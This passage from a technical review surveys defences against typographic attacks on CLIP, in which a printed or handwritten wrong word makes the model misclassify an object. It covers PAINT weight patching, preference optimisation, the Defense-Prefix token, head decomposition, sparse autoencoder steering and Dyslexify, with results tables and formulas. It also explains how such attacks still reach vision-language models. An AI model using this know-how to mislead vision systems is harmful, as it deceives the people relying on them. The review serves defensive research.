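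The gain averaged 8 points over the three real sets, compared with 15 on the printed words. Part of the reason may be that the printed tests closely resembled the training images. Azuma and Matsui followed PAINT's recipe for both, cropping each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and adding the word in one of three typefaces at random. A patch that partly depends on the look of this print would work less well on words written in marker pen. The tests also differ in their label lists and photographs, so the gap cannot be attributed to handwriting alone.

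All these figures are for one small encoder. PAINT's advantage on larger models was measured on its general patching tasks, and Azuma and Matsui's results do not show whether it extends to typographic attacks.

### Broad transfer

Ilharco and colleagues found cases where patching on one task raised accuracy on others, even when the tasks had no classes in common. This effect, which they called broad transfer, matters for typographic attacks because nobody can collect training images for every combination of object and word an attacker might use.

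Azuma and Matsui's results fit this pattern. Their patching data covered 100 ImageNet classes, which do not include the car models, textures or land-use types in the other datasets. Accuracy on attacked images still rose by 12 points on car models, 11 on textures and 12 on satellite images.

Clean accuracy fell on all three datasets, so better object recognition cannot explain these gains. On flowers, the patched model's accuracy fell by 1.6 points on images without a printed word and rose by 23.6 points on images with one. Fine-tuning must have changed how the encoder handles images containing text, and this change carried over to unfamiliar classes. The simplest explanation is that the model learned to give printed text less weight in general.

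A printed word still lowered the patched encoder's accuracy by 22 points on car models and 21 points on satellite images. CLIP has trouble distinguishing the classes in both datasets, so the object's lead over the word is probably small to begin with. On everyday objects, which CLIP recognises easily, the remaining loss was only 5 points.

### Less weight on the word or less ability to read

Several changes inside the encoder could produce these results. The attention heads might carry less information about letters to the class token, or they might carry as much as before while other components strengthen the object's contribution. The word might also still be present in the final vector, but in a direction that no longer matches the class sentences. PAINT can't distinguish these possibilities, because fine-tuning can adjust tens of millions of weights at once and averaging the old and new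 weights doesn't show which changes matter.

Testing whether the patched encoder can still match a picture of plain text to the right word would help show whether the patch removed reading or only changed which answer scores highest. Both tests in PAINT's typographic experiment score whether the model names the scene or object, so they reveal little about whether it can still read the word. Azuma and Matsui's comparison has the same limitation. Clean accuracy on ordinary photographs does not resolve the question either, because few of those photographs require reading.

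An encoder that still reads text but gives more weight to objects could be used to read street signs and book covers. It might also remain open to attack in a system that uses its output differently, such as one that passes the patch tokens to a language model.

### A later method with an adjustable strength

Afzali and colleagues also retrained CLIP on attacked images, but instead of averaging weights, they limited the change to the model by adapting preference optimisation, a family of methods for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Each training example consists of an attacked image, a preferred caption that names the object and a rejected caption that names the written word. An unchanged copy of CLIP serves as a reference.

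With the text encoder fixed, the training signal for one image depends on

$$h=s\,(u_{\text{new}}-u_{\text{old}})\cdot(v_{\text{object}}-v_{\text{word}})$$

where *u* is the image vector from the new or the old encoder, *v* is a caption's vector and *s* is CLIP's similarity scale. At the start the two encoders are identical, so *h* is 0. It grows as the image vector moves towards the object's caption and away from the word's. One version of the loss, known as direct preference optimisation, is −log σ(β*h*). Here σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting that controls how far the new model may depart from the old one. The larger *h* becomes, the weaker the push from that image. PAINT lets fine-tuning run and then retreats by one fraction for all weights, while this loss slows down separately for each image. An additional term penalises changed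 predictions on clean images.

The researchers trained on ImageNet-100 and compared their results with Azuma and Matsui's figures for PAINT on eight datasets. Their best version reached 51.7% on attacked images, against 46.3% for PAINT and 31.3% for plain CLIP. Its clean accuracy was about 57.1%, close to PAINT's 56.7% and below CLIP's 58.7%. Much of the lead over PAINT comes from satellite images, where it was almost 20 points, while the lead on the other seven datasets averaged a little over 3 points. The comparison includes PAINT at only one value of α, so a different value might have narrowed the gap.

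In a second experiment, Afzali and colleagues trained a matrix *W* on top of the encoders and then varied its strength without further training. Any matrix can be written as *W* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* only rotate or reflect vectors and the diagonal matrix Σ stretches or shrinks them along certain directions. They raised the stretching factors to a power *t*:

$$W_t=U\,\Sigma^{t}\,V^{\top}$$

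At *t* = 0 every factor is 1, so the similarities are the same as in the original CLIP. At *t* = 1 the matrix has its trained strength. Because *W* acts on both the image and the text vector, a direction with a factor of 0.8 contributes 0.64 times its original amount to the similarity at *t* = 1, about 0.17 times at *t* = 4 and 1.56 times at *t* = −1. Like PAINT's α, *t* sets the strength of the defence after training, but *t* can also be negative, which biases the model towards the written word.

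Between −4 and 4, higher values of *t* made the model choose the object more often and the word less often. Afzali and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between object detection and OCR, and take it as a sign that the two are linearly separable in CLIP's vectors. The evidence for this is weak because they measure OCR by the attack success rate, which tends to fall whenever object accuracy rises, whether or not the two abilities occupy separate directions. Wang and colleagues' results with mirrored images suggest instead that the two are entangled.

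### What the patch requires

PAINT needs a training run and, like the projection, labelled photographs. The need for gradient-based training is one reason *Dyslexify* (2025) introduced an alternative defence based on attention heads.

Azuma and Matsui raise the same two objections to PAINT as to the projection. Stored image vectors have to be updated, which is more work with PAINT because every image has to pass through the new encoder. The patch does not transfer directly to RegionCLIP either.

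Only people who can edit a model's weights can use PAINT. *QuISE* (2026), a defence that alters text in the input image, identifies this as an obstacle to using PAINT with closed commercial models. The company that runs such a model could still apply the patch itself.

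## 2023: A learned prefix token in the text prompt

Azuma and Matsui left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and altered only the sentences that name the classes. Their method, Defense-Prefix, puts one artificial word before each class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". The image encoder produces the same vector for each picture as it did before. The defence works outside the image encoder, by changing the text vectors that CLIP compares with the picture's vector.

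### One artificial word

CLIP's text encoder splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a fixed table. A transformer then turns these vectors, in order, into the text vector *v*. The prefix is one extra vector of the same kind as those in the table, with 512 numbers for CLIP ViT-B/32. These numbers start as small random values and are the only ones that training adjusts.

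The idea comes from image generation, where researchers had taught models an artificial word such as [V] so that "a [V] dog" would produce pictures of one particular dog. Azuma and Matsui call this approach class-prefix learning. The prefix leaves the user's sentence in place, so it can be added to any prompt that contains a class name. Ordinary prompt learning replaces the whole sentence around the class name with learned vectors and needs new training for each task.

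The prefix's learned vector doesn't match any word a user can type, so adding it requires access to the text encoder's input vectors. A company that offers CLIP only as a hosted service may not provide that access.

### The defence loss and the identity loss

The training data consist of pairs. Each pair contains a photograph from ImageNet-100 and a copy with a wrong class name printed on it. Let *u* be the vector of the clean image, *ũ* the vector of the attacked copy, and *v*ⱼ and *v*′ⱼ the vectors of the sentence for class *j* without and with the prefix. The usual softmax gives the probabilities *p* for the ordinary sentences and *p*′ for the prefixed ones:

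$$p'(j\mid u)=\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(u,v'_j)\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(s\cos(u,v'_k)\big)}$$

The defence loss is small when the prefixed sentences lead to the correct class *y* on the attacked image:

$$L_{\text{defence}}=-\log p'(y\mid \tilde u)$$

The identity loss compares the two sets of probabilities on the clean image. It is zero when they agree and grows as they diverge:

$$L_{\text{identity}}=\sum_j p(j\mid u)\,\log\frac{p(j\mid u)}{p'(j\mid u)}$$

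Training minimises the sum of the two, with three times the weight on the second:

$$L=L_{\text{defence}}+3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

Suppose a change to the prefix raises the probability of "dog" on an attacked dog photograph from 0.3 to 0.8. The defence loss falls from 1.20 to 0.22. If the same change moves the clean photograph from 90% "dog" and 10% "wolf" to 80% and 20%, the identity loss rises from 0 to about 0.04. This adds 0.11 to the total loss after weighting, so the total still falls. The identity loss doesn't use the correct label, so it preserves CLIP's original answers on clean images, including the wrong ones.

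Each training step uses one of 81 sentence templates, such as "a blurry photo of the ..." or "a sculpture of a ...", which keeps the prefix from depending on a single wording. Like the projection and PAINT, the method needs labelled photographs, because calculating the defence loss requires knowing what each picture shows.

### How moving the class vectors weakens a word

In the earlier example with three numbers per vector, the apple with a note had the image vector *u* = (0.6, 0, 0.8), where the third number measures how strongly the written word "iPod" appears. The "apple" sentence had *a* = (1, 0, 0) and the "iPod" sentence had *p* = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The word won by 0.64 to 0.60. Suppose that the prefix leaves "apple" where it is and turns the "iPod" sentence away from the writing, to *p*′ = (0, 0.8, 0.6). Then

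$$\cos(u,a)=0.60,\qquad \cos(u,p')=0.8\times0.6=0.48$$

and the apple wins, although *u* hasn't changed. A clean photograph of a real iPod, (0, 1, 0), even gains from the move, because its cosine with the "iPod" sentence rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

The prefix has to move different class vectors in different directions. If it added the same vector *d* to all of them, every dot product with the image vector *u* would change by the same amount, *u* · *d*, and the ranking would stay the same apart from small effects of vector length. The prefix must weaken the information about how "iPod" is spelled in the "iPod" sentence and how "dog" is spelled in the "dog" sentence. A single learned vector can do this only because the transformer combines it with the class name that follows.

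Class vectors can also point partly away from the writing direction, which helps when the directions for words and objects overlap. In the harder version of the example, the written word moved the image vector along (0, 0.8, 0.6), close to the direction of a real iPod, and gave the apple the vector (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Dropping the third number failed to stop the attack, while removing the word's whole direction made CLIP mislabel a red iPod. Moving the "iPod" sentence's vector to (0, 0.96, −0.28) solves both problems. Its cosine with the attacked apple is 0.48, below the 0.60 for "apple", and its cosine with the red iPod is 0.77, above 0.60. Training may not find such a good position for every class when thousands of classes share one prefix.

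To look for the change in spelling, Azuma and Matsui generated images from prompts with VQGAN and CLIP, as Materzyńska and colleagues had done. The images for "peas", "corn" and "flower" contained the written words when the prompts had no prefix. When the prefix was added, the images still showed the subject, but the letters formed nonsense strings. This suggests that the prefixed prompts lose the spelling of the particular word while still matching the general look of print. The evidence is a handful of images, without a count like the one in the projection experiment.

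### Photographing RTA-100

Azuma and Matsui counted a total of only 281 photographs in the two existing datasets of real typographic attacks, so they built a larger one, RTA-100 (Real-world Typographic Attack). It contains 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories, and each object has a tag naming a different category from the 100. One photograph shows a frisbee with a tag that reads "pen".

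The tags came in four colours, and the writing in four pen colours and three styles (normal, bold and italic). Azuma and Matsui chose the combinations at random before taking the pictures with an iPhone X from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away, keeping the whole word visible.

Westerhoff and colleagues consider the range of objects, words and scenes in RTA-100 relatively narrow, but the dataset is still in use. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used it to test their own defence, along with Defense-Prefix on five newer encoders.

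### Accuracy on clean and attacked images

The main comparison uses CLIP ViT-B/32. The clean and printed columns show averages over the same ten datasets, and the last column shows the average over Disentangling, PAINT's photographs and RTA-100.

| Method | Clean images | Printed wrong words | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
| Forget to spell | 49.50% | 37.44% | 63.61% |
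| PAINT | 59.63% | 49.93% | 55.00% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |

The prefix raised accuracy by almost 18 points on real labels and by almost 10 on printed words, but lowered it by 0.6 points on clean images. Its small lead over the projection on real labels is weak evidence that it works better there, because the average gives PAINT's 110 photographs the same weight as RTA-100's 1,000. If every photograph counts equally, the prefix gets 773 of 1,281 right, the projection 770 and undefended CLIP 601. The main reason to prefer the prefix over the projection is its higher accuracy on clean images.

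PAINT did better on printed words and worse on real labels. Azuma and Matsui conclude that their learned prefix is more robust to changes in the appearance of text. This is plausible because only PAINT could adapt the image encoder to the print in the training images. Training a prefix can only make a class sentence match the encoder's output less closely, which may carry over more easily to handwriting.

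The prefix's effect again varied by dataset. Clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points on textures and 2.5 on flower species, but rose slightly on ImageNet, everyday objects and satellite images. Under attack, the prefix raised accuracy from 64.0% to 79.5% on everyday objects but only from 4.9% to 9.7% on satellite images. Even with the prefix, a printed word still lowered accuracy by about 17 points on average.

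A year later, Wang and colleagues got better results on the same tests without training. Their full mirror method scored 68.7% on real labels, 50.1% on printed words and 62.0% on clean images. However, it processes each image twice, while the prefix adds no work for the image encoder.

In all thirteen attack tests, the misleading word is one of the labels the model can choose, so Azuma and Matsui's results don't show whether the prefix also protects against related words, such as "meow" for a Siamese cat.

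### Position, number of tokens and losses

Azuma and Matsui also trained variants of the prefix to see which choices mattered. The first row is the standard method, and a dash marks a result they did not report.

| Variant | Clean images | Printed wrong words | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token before the class name | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |
| One token at the start of the sentence | 60.50% | 44.13% | 63.11% |
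| One token at the end of the sentence | 61.09% | 37.82% | 55.69% |
| Two tokens before the class name | 59.57% | 43.41% | 60.41% |
| Three tokens before the class name | 47.30% | 34.23% | 48.07% |
| Trained with the identity loss only | 61.72% | 35.19% | 51.16% |
| Trained with the defence loss only | 55.43% | – | – |

The token works best directly before the class name, nearly as well at the start of the sentence, and clearly worse at the end. This is probably because CLIP's text encoder processes a sentence in one direction, so a token can affect only the tokens after it. A prefix at the end therefore cannot affect how the encoder processes the class name.

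Adding tokens made the method worse. Three tokens reduced even clean accuracy by 14 points, which the identity loss should have discouraged. A longer prefix should be able to do at least roughly what a shorter one does, so the extra vectors may have made training harder by adding more numbers to adjust.

Removing the identity loss lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points. The drop was largest on textures, where accuracy fell to 30.8%, compared with 40.6% for the standard prefix and 44.6% for plain CLIP. Textures differ a lot from the objects in ImageNet-100, so the defence loss alone apparently produced a prefix that distorted the meaning of unfamiliar class names.

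The identity loss alone should leave CLIP's behaviour unchanged, and Azuma and Matsui describe the result as similar to the original. Yet accuracy on real labels rose by 4.3 points without any training against attacks. Small changes to a prompt can evidently shift these scores by several points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

The weight of the identity loss mattered little. Across five values from 2 to 4, accuracy varied by less than a point on clean images, by about a point on printed words and by two points on real labels. A weight of 4 did slightly better than the chosen weight of 3 on all three.

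### The same prefix in an object detector

An object detector finds and names the objects in a picture. RegionCLIP computes a vector for each of many rectangular regions and compares it with the class vectors. The class vectors come from CLIP's text encoder, so a prefix trained with the corresponding CLIP model can be added directly to the detector's prompts. Azuma and Matsui trained a prefix for RN50x4, the model this version of RegionCLIP is based on, and did no further training on the detector.

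They tested it on COCO and LVIS, two collections of everyday scenes. LVIS has many more object categories. For the attack, a program printed a wrong word inside the box around each object. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds and names more objects correctly with fewer false detections. In half of the tests the detector received the correct boxes and only had to name their contents, and in the other half it used boxes proposed by another network.

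| Test | Clean, without → with prefix | Attacked, without → with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, correct boxes | 65.5 → 65.6 | 25.0 → 41.0 |
| LVIS, correct boxes | 50.2 → 49.9 | 31.9 → 38.1 |
| COCO, proposed boxes | 29.6 → 29.6 | 11.0 → 14.4 |
| LVIS, proposed boxes | 11.1 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 6.3 |

The attack sharply lowered RegionCLIP's precision, even though its image encoder had been trained further. In one picture, the detector labelled a car as a handbag, and the prefix corrected the error. With correct boxes, the prefix recovered about 40% of the lost precision on COCO and a third on LVIS. With proposed boxes, which are closer to ordinary use, it recovered only about 18% on both. The prefix barely changed scores on clean images.

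Methods that edit the image vector can also work in a detector if they don't depend on a trained matrix. Wang and colleagues applied their mirror method to RegionCLIP and showed examples where it helped, including a price tag that the detector had mistaken for a papaya because the fruit's name was on it. They gave no detection scores for comparison.

### What stays in the image vector

Defense-Prefix leaves the written word in the image vector, where it can still be matched with other prompts. When Wang and colleagues gave unedited CLIP sentences of the form "text of ...", it picked the word on the tag for 40.3% of the photographs in RTA-100. *Dyslexify* reports that simple linear classifiers trained on the last layer's class token identified printed words with over 99% accuracy in every OpenCLIP model tested.

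The prefix therefore doesn't protect systems that use the image features without CLIP's text encoder. An image-to-image search engine has no class sentence in which to put the prefix, and neither does a classifier trained directly on image vectors, such as the one Goh and colleagues attacked in 2021.

Large vision-language models are the most important systems that the prefix cannot protect. Liu, Ye and colleagues point out in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) that these models often have no class token and rely on all the patch tokens instead. The language model receives these tokens directly, and a word in CLIP's text prompt cannot alter them. Protecting these models requires changing the image, the vision encoder or the language model.

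Where CLIP's text encoder is in use, users can switch the defence on or off for each query because the prefix leaves the image vector unchanged. In a photo library with stored vectors, someone looking for dogs can search for "a photo of a [DP] dog" and avoid pictures that merely contain the word. Someone looking for a book by its title can search the same vectors without the prefix. The projection offers a similar choice if the library keeps the original vectors, while PAINT would require a second set.

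## 2024 to 2025: Locating text features and steering them with sparse autoencoders

The projection, PAINT and the prefix all reduced the influence of written words without showing which parts of the image encoder add information about those words to the final vector. Researchers then began to examine the encoder's individual components. If a few components supply most of the information about text, a defence can suppress those and leave the rest unchanged.

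### The image vector as a sum over heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, started from the fact that every component of a vision transformer adds its output to the residual stream. The image vector is therefore a sum:

$$u=P z_0+\sum_{l,h,i}P\,x_{l,h,i}+\sum_{l}P\,m_l$$

Here *z*₀ is the class token's starting value, *x* with the indices *l*, *h* and *i* is what head *h* in layer *l* copies from token *i* to the class token, *m* is what each layer's feed-forward network adds, and *P* is the final linear map. (The encoder also normalises the class token before applying *P*. The researchers account for this with the mean and spread measured on each image.)

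Adding up one head's terms over all tokens gives that head's contribution to *u*. The contribution has the same number of dimensions as CLIP's text vectors, so its dot product with a sentence's vector measures how far the head moves the image's representation towards that sentence.

To find which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages over ImageNet. Replacing all the feed-forward terms lowered the accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-L-14 only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Replacing the attention terms also made little difference until the replacements reached the last four of the 24 layers, which together contain 64 heads.

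They then labelled these heads with a procedure called TextSpan. It starts with 3,498 short, mostly general image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each description, it measures how much its dot product with the head's contribution varies across images, and picks the description that varies most. It then removes the chosen description's direction from the head's contributions and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats.

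### Heads that respond to letters

For head 8 in layer 22 (counting both from 0), the first five descriptions were "A photo with the letter V" and the same sentence with F, D, T and X. Information about letters isn't confined to that head, because the descriptions for head 11 in layer 23 also started with letters, N and J, before continuing with "Serendipitous discovery" and "A fin". The descriptions for head 10 in layer 23 were about numbers, either written numerals or counts of people or objects.

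The labels depend on the pool of descriptions. After seeing the first results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of certain kinds, including letters. The letter descriptions name single characters, so they cannot show whether a head encodes whole words.

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) examined the direction along which each head's output varies most in the same encoder. For the letter head, this single direction gave almost the same descriptions as TextSpan gave for the whole output. The paper also confirmed that head 10 in layer 23 responds to numbers, and found it highly active on two datasets of digits.

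Another of their experiments suggests that few heads are needed to read digits. They kept 5% of the heads, about 19 of 384, and set everything else in the sum to zero. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 54% to 85% when they used labelled examples to choose the heads, and to 74% when they chose the heads whose output correlated best with the full image vector. It fell to 25% when they chose heads at random.

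The letter head behaves differently in the patch tokens, where its main direction matched descriptions such as "An irregular shape" and "vast natural landscape", and letters appeared only in the second direction. Its label, which is based on the class token, may therefore be unreliable for systems that use the patch tokens.

Neither group muted the letter head to test whether CLIP would resist typographic attacks. Gandelsman and colleagues did mute other heads on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that often mislead the model. Averaging out the heads labelled with locations raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Averaging out ten randomly chosen heads instead gave 57.7% in the best of five trials. On the larger ViT-H-14, averaging out the location heads raised accuracy by only six points.

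Their sum also covers only direct contributions. If an early head gathers information about letters into a patch token and a later head copies the result to the class token, the sum attributes the whole effect to the later head. Finding the heads that cause CLIP to answer with the word requires ablating them, as *Dyslexify* did in 2025.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A head may carry several kinds of information, and so may a single number in the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder looks for finer units. It rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of a few learned feature vectors *n*, each of length 1:

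$$f_j(x)=\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+c_j)$$

$$x=\sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

The first line is the encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is present. The second is the decoder, where *b* is a constant vector and ε(*x*) is the error, the part of the input that the sum does not reproduce. Training lowers the squared error and penalises the total of the activations, so that most of them are zero for any input. The Top-K variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations.

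In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after each of the 12 layers of CLIP ViT-B/32. Each autoencoder represents the stream's 768 values in terms of 49,152 features.

Steering means encoding an activation, changing some feature activations, decoding, and letting the rest of the encoder continue from the result. If *F* is the set of chosen features and *s* their new activation, then

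$$x'=x+\sum_{j\in F}\big(s-f_j(x)\big)\,n_j$$

Setting *s* to 0 mutes the features. On an image where they are already inactive, nothing changes.

This can solve the problem in the three-number example where the projection failed. In the harder version, the attacked apple had the vector (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Suppose that a sparse autoencoder has learned the written word's direction, *n* = (0, 0.8, 0.6), as a feature vector and detects the word with *w* = (0, 0, 1.67). On the attacked apple, the feature's activation is 0.8, and muting it leaves (0.6, 0, 0), a plain apple. On the clean red iPod, (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation is 0, so the picture keeps its correct label. The autoencoder can use one direction to detect the writing and another to remove it, whereas an orthogonal projection has to use the same direction for both.

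### Measuring how well a feature steers

Joseph and colleagues first measured what happens to CLIP's answers when a feature is turned up. They compared the image vector with 5,000 words, turned the similarities into probabilities, and repeated this after setting one feature to a high activation in all patches. The feature's steerability is the squared change in probability, added up over the words *v* and averaged over the images *i*:

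$$S_f=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_v\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2$$

The original probability is spread thinly over thousands of words. The score is close to 1 if steering moves all of it to one word, and about 0.1 if steering spreads it evenly over ten. Steering a "dragon" feature moved nearly all the probability to a single word, while steering an "apache" feature spread it over words connected with helicopters.

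The researchers counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.1 at an activation of 150. Larger activations changed nothing. Of 12,000 features sampled from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100 of those steered almost perfectly. In the deeper layers, typically 10 to 15% of features were steerable.

A similar share of the original neurons were steerable, but they gave access to far fewer words. In a sample of a quarter of the neurons and a quarter of the features in the last layer, the neurons reached about 50 of the 5,000 words and the features about 550. The sample contained 64 times as many features as neurons, so the advantage comes from the number of features, not from better control by each one.

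The score does not account for meaning. As the researchers point out, a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally gets the same score as one that promotes two synonyms. The test also turns features far up, whereas a defence turns them off, so a feature can pass the test and still make little difference when turned off if its normal activation is low.

### Which layers work best

The researchers compared the layers on two tests with misleading visual cues. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, CLIP classified each person's gender while the researchers muted features for blond hair. In Waterbirds, they muted features for the background. The table gives accuracy on the worst-classified group, with layers numbered from 0 to 11. Under the strict rule, the researchers chose features that improved both overall and worst-group accuracy on validation images. The relaxed rule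 allowed other groups to lose up to four points.

| Test | Original | Best result, strict | Best result, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 86.7% (layer 9) |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) | 36.6% (layer 5) |

Under the strict rule, muting random features or the original model's neurons in the same way gave almost no improvement. Joseph and colleagues conclude that middle layers work best. They suggest that diffuse cues such as a background separate more cleanly in earlier layers, before the encoder mixes them with other information, while local cues such as hair separate more cleanly in later layers.

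Two tasks are little evidence for such a rule, and the strict gains are small. The CelebA percentages change in steps consistent with a group of 180 portraits, so the best strict result corresponds to six more correct answers.

### Muting the features for print

For typographic attacks, Joseph and colleagues worked only on the last layer. They took photographs from ImageNet-100, printed a misleading word on a copy of each, and compared the average activation of every feature on the two sets. The chosen features were those that rose by more than a threshold τ:

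$$F=\{\,j:\ \bar f_j(\text{attacked})>\bar f_j(\text{clean})+\tau\,\}$$

They then added every feature whose vector had a cosine similarity above λ with that of a feature already chosen, to catch text features the first step had missed. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.2, the final set had 495 features, about 1% of the total. A cosine similarity of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, so the added features can differ a good deal from those chosen in the first step.

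Comparing the averages doesn't use the objects' labels, unlike training the projection, PAINT and the prefix. Tuning the two thresholds by classification accuracy still requires labels.

The table shows object accuracy on the three sets of real photographs.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Muted features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
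| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Muting the features lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points, about the same as the average drop from the prefix in Azuma and Matsui's tests. The undefended scores are 11 to 19 points higher than Azuma and Matsui's, so the weights, prompts or label lists probably differ, and only comparisons within this table are reliable.

Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance. On its own, their method beats the prefix only on PAINT, by about one photograph, and does worse on the other two sets. Combining the two methods gives the best or joint best score on all three sets, but the improvement over the prefix is clear only on Disentangling, where the two defences seem to correct partly different errors. The comparison leaves out Wang and colleagues' stronger mirror method.

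Only a normalisation and a linear map follow the last layer, so an edit there comes nearly as late as the 2022 projection and has the same difficulty restoring information that the word displaced earlier. Joseph and colleagues chose the last layer for simplicity, so their results don't show whether a middle layer would have worked better here too.

### Text features in ordinary photographs

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for errors that text causes when nobody is attacking the model. They trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 features on the last layer's class token in several CLIP models. The ViT-L/14 features included some for captions, watermarks, the character "O" or "0", car logos and electronics brands.

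A feature can be highly active without affecting the answer, so they also estimated each feature's effect on the similarity *y* between an image and a sentence:

$$R_j=y-y\big|_{f_j=0}\;\approx\;f_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_j}$$

The exact difference requires a separate calculation for every feature, while the derivative estimates it for all features at once. The researchers checked the estimates by removing the highest-ranked features and measuring how much the similarity fell. Their ranking worked better than one based only on how well a feature's vector matches the sentence, which ignores how active the feature is and what else the image vector contains.

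They then searched ImageNet's training photographs for errors in CLIP ViT-B/16. For each class, they calculated the usual effect of every feature on photographs of that class. In photographs of other things that scored high for the class, they flagged features whose effect was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. They checked the flagged cases by hand and found 232 recurring errors. Of these, 21 came from text in the picture, 76 from words with several meanings, 78 from compound nouns and 57 from other misleading visual cues.

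Text thus misleads CLIP even in photographs nobody has tampered with, although it accounts for only 9% of the errors found. The count only roughly indicates how common such errors are, because it covers one model and depends on the thresholds and the manual check.

The researchers measured how often a true photograph of a class scored higher than a misleading one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the text errors, using ImageNet's full class names in the prompts and averaging over three sentence templates raised this measure by 0.117 (standard error 0.033). Either change alone raised it by about half as much, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a short printed word matches a longer prompt less well. Linear classifiers trained on the image vectors did better on these pictures than text prompts did, though deliberate attacks can also cause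 errors in such classifiers.

### Error, mixed features and training images

A sparse autoencoder can suppress only the information it has captured. Joseph and colleagues trained Top-K autoencoders with 64 active features, which explained between 68% and 83% of the variance in the residual stream, depending on the layer, and 78% in the last layer. Capturing more of the variance requires more active features. In another set of autoencoders, trained on the output of a feed-forward network, the explained variance rose from 77% to 98% as the average number of active features per token grew from 368 to 1,841.

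A steered encoder can either keep or drop the error term, which holds the details that the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Dropping it removes those details from every image, while keeping it preserves them, including any information they contain about the word. Joseph and colleagues probably kept it. When they muted random features in the 64-feature versions, both accuracies on CelebA stayed exactly at their original values in all 12 layers under the strict rule, which would be very unlikely if the encoder had been running on an incomplete reconstruction. Keeping the error term helps explain the small loss on clean images and may be one reason the attacks still often succeed.

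Features may also mix text with other content. In the three-number example, suppose the feature for the written word also responds weakly to the device and has an activation of 0.2 on the clean red iPod. Muting the feature changes the cosines to 0.63 with "iPod" and 0.68 with "apple", so the model mislabels a picture that contains no writing. Joseph and colleagues show that the images that most strongly activate their chosen features contain print, but this is little evidence about what activates those features weakly.

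Dreyer and colleagues measured a feature's clarity by how much the images that activated it most had in common. By this measure, most features in ViT-L/14 were hard to interpret, though those that activated more strongly tended to be clearer (correlation 0.75). The researchers acknowledge that some features may still have several meanings, and that looking only at the last layer may miss what happens in earlier ones.

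The choice of training images matters because an autoencoder learns features for what appears often in them. Joseph and colleagues trained their general-purpose autoencoders on ImageNet, to cover as many kinds of features as possible, and trained others on CelebA and Waterbirds. Specialising helped little, since under the strict rule the best CelebA version only matched the general ones and the Waterbirds version brought no improvement in any layer.

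Handwritten notes are rarer in ImageNet than logos and watermarks, so the autoencoder may lack features for some of their effect. The test on clean images has a similar weakness, since Joseph and colleagues measured the loss only on ImageNet, which also supplied the autoencoder's training images. They report no clean results on datasets such as car models and satellite images, where PAINT lost most, and they didn't test whether the steered encoder can still read text. A 2026 defence fits a separate sparse transcoder to each attention head, which ties every text feature to the head that produces it.

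## 2025: Switching off the attention heads that read

Gandelsman and colleagues had labelled heads that respond to letters, but had not tested whether muting them would stop a typographic attack. Joseph and colleagues had muted text features only after the last layer. Lorenz Hufe and colleagues released *Dyslexify* in August 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. *Dyslexify* tests individual heads by ablation. It looks for heads that carry written words to the class token and sets their contribution to zero, without training any weights.

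### Where printed words reach the class token

The researchers first looked for the layer at which CLIP has identified a written word. They used ImageNet-100 photographs with wrong class names printed at random places in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial. Each attacked image had two labels, one for the object and one for the word.

They then trained two linear probes on the class token at each layer of five OpenCLIP encoders, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. A linear probe is a simple classifier. From an activation *h* it computes a score for each class *c*,

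$$\text{score}_c=w_c\cdot h+b_c$$

and picks the class with the highest score. If the probe succeeds, the activation contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

The probe for the object improved gradually from layer to layer. The probe for the word did badly in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network, and ended above 99% in every model.

Within each layer, attention usually raised the accuracy of both probes and the feed-forward network usually lowered it. To find out why, the researchers measured the intrinsic dimensionality of the class token in ViT-B, which is the number of directions needed to describe most of its variation across images. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions, from largest to smallest, it is the smallest *k* for which

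$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}\ge 0.95$$

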